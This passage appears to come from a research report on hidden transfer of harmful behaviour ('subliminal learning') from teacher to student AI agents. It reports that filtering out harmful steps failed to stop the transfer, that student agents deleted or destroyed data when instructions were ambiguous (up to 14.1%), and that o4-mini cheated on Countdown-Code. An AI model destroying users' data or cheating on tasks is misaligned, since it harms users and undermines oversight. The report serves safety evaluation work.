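| Harmful runs with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful runs left intact | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made no measurable difference, so developers may not be able to rely on step filters to remove misconduct. But Dixit measured leaking with 1,000 answers to a single prompt, and another scenario might give a different result. The trained models also showed no scheming in separate tests. Unlike most computer-use data, the runs contained no written thoughts.

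*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the underlying effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training small additions to a model and leaving its original weights unchanged. The paper studies chat models, but Dang and colleagues and Dixit both used LoRA. If the argument extends to agents, developers who train all of a model's weights may face less risk.

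These results seem to conflict with Countdown-Code, where removing the cheating examples worked well. Differences between the teachers could explain this. In Countdown-Code, o4-mini cheated occasionally without encouragement, whereas Dang and colleagues trained their teacher to be destructive and Dixit's runs came from a prompt that asked for harm. Filtering may be enough when the teacher misbehaves only rarely, but not when it has a strong harmful tendency.

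When the prompt forbade destruction, nearly all of Dang and colleagues' student models destroyed something in no more than 3% of trials, though one group reached 14.1%. The destructive habit appeared mainly when the instructions left a choice, so Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks as well as inspecting the data. Developers could ask a computer-use model to "tidy up" a synthetic inbox, then check the database to see whether it archived or deleted the messages.
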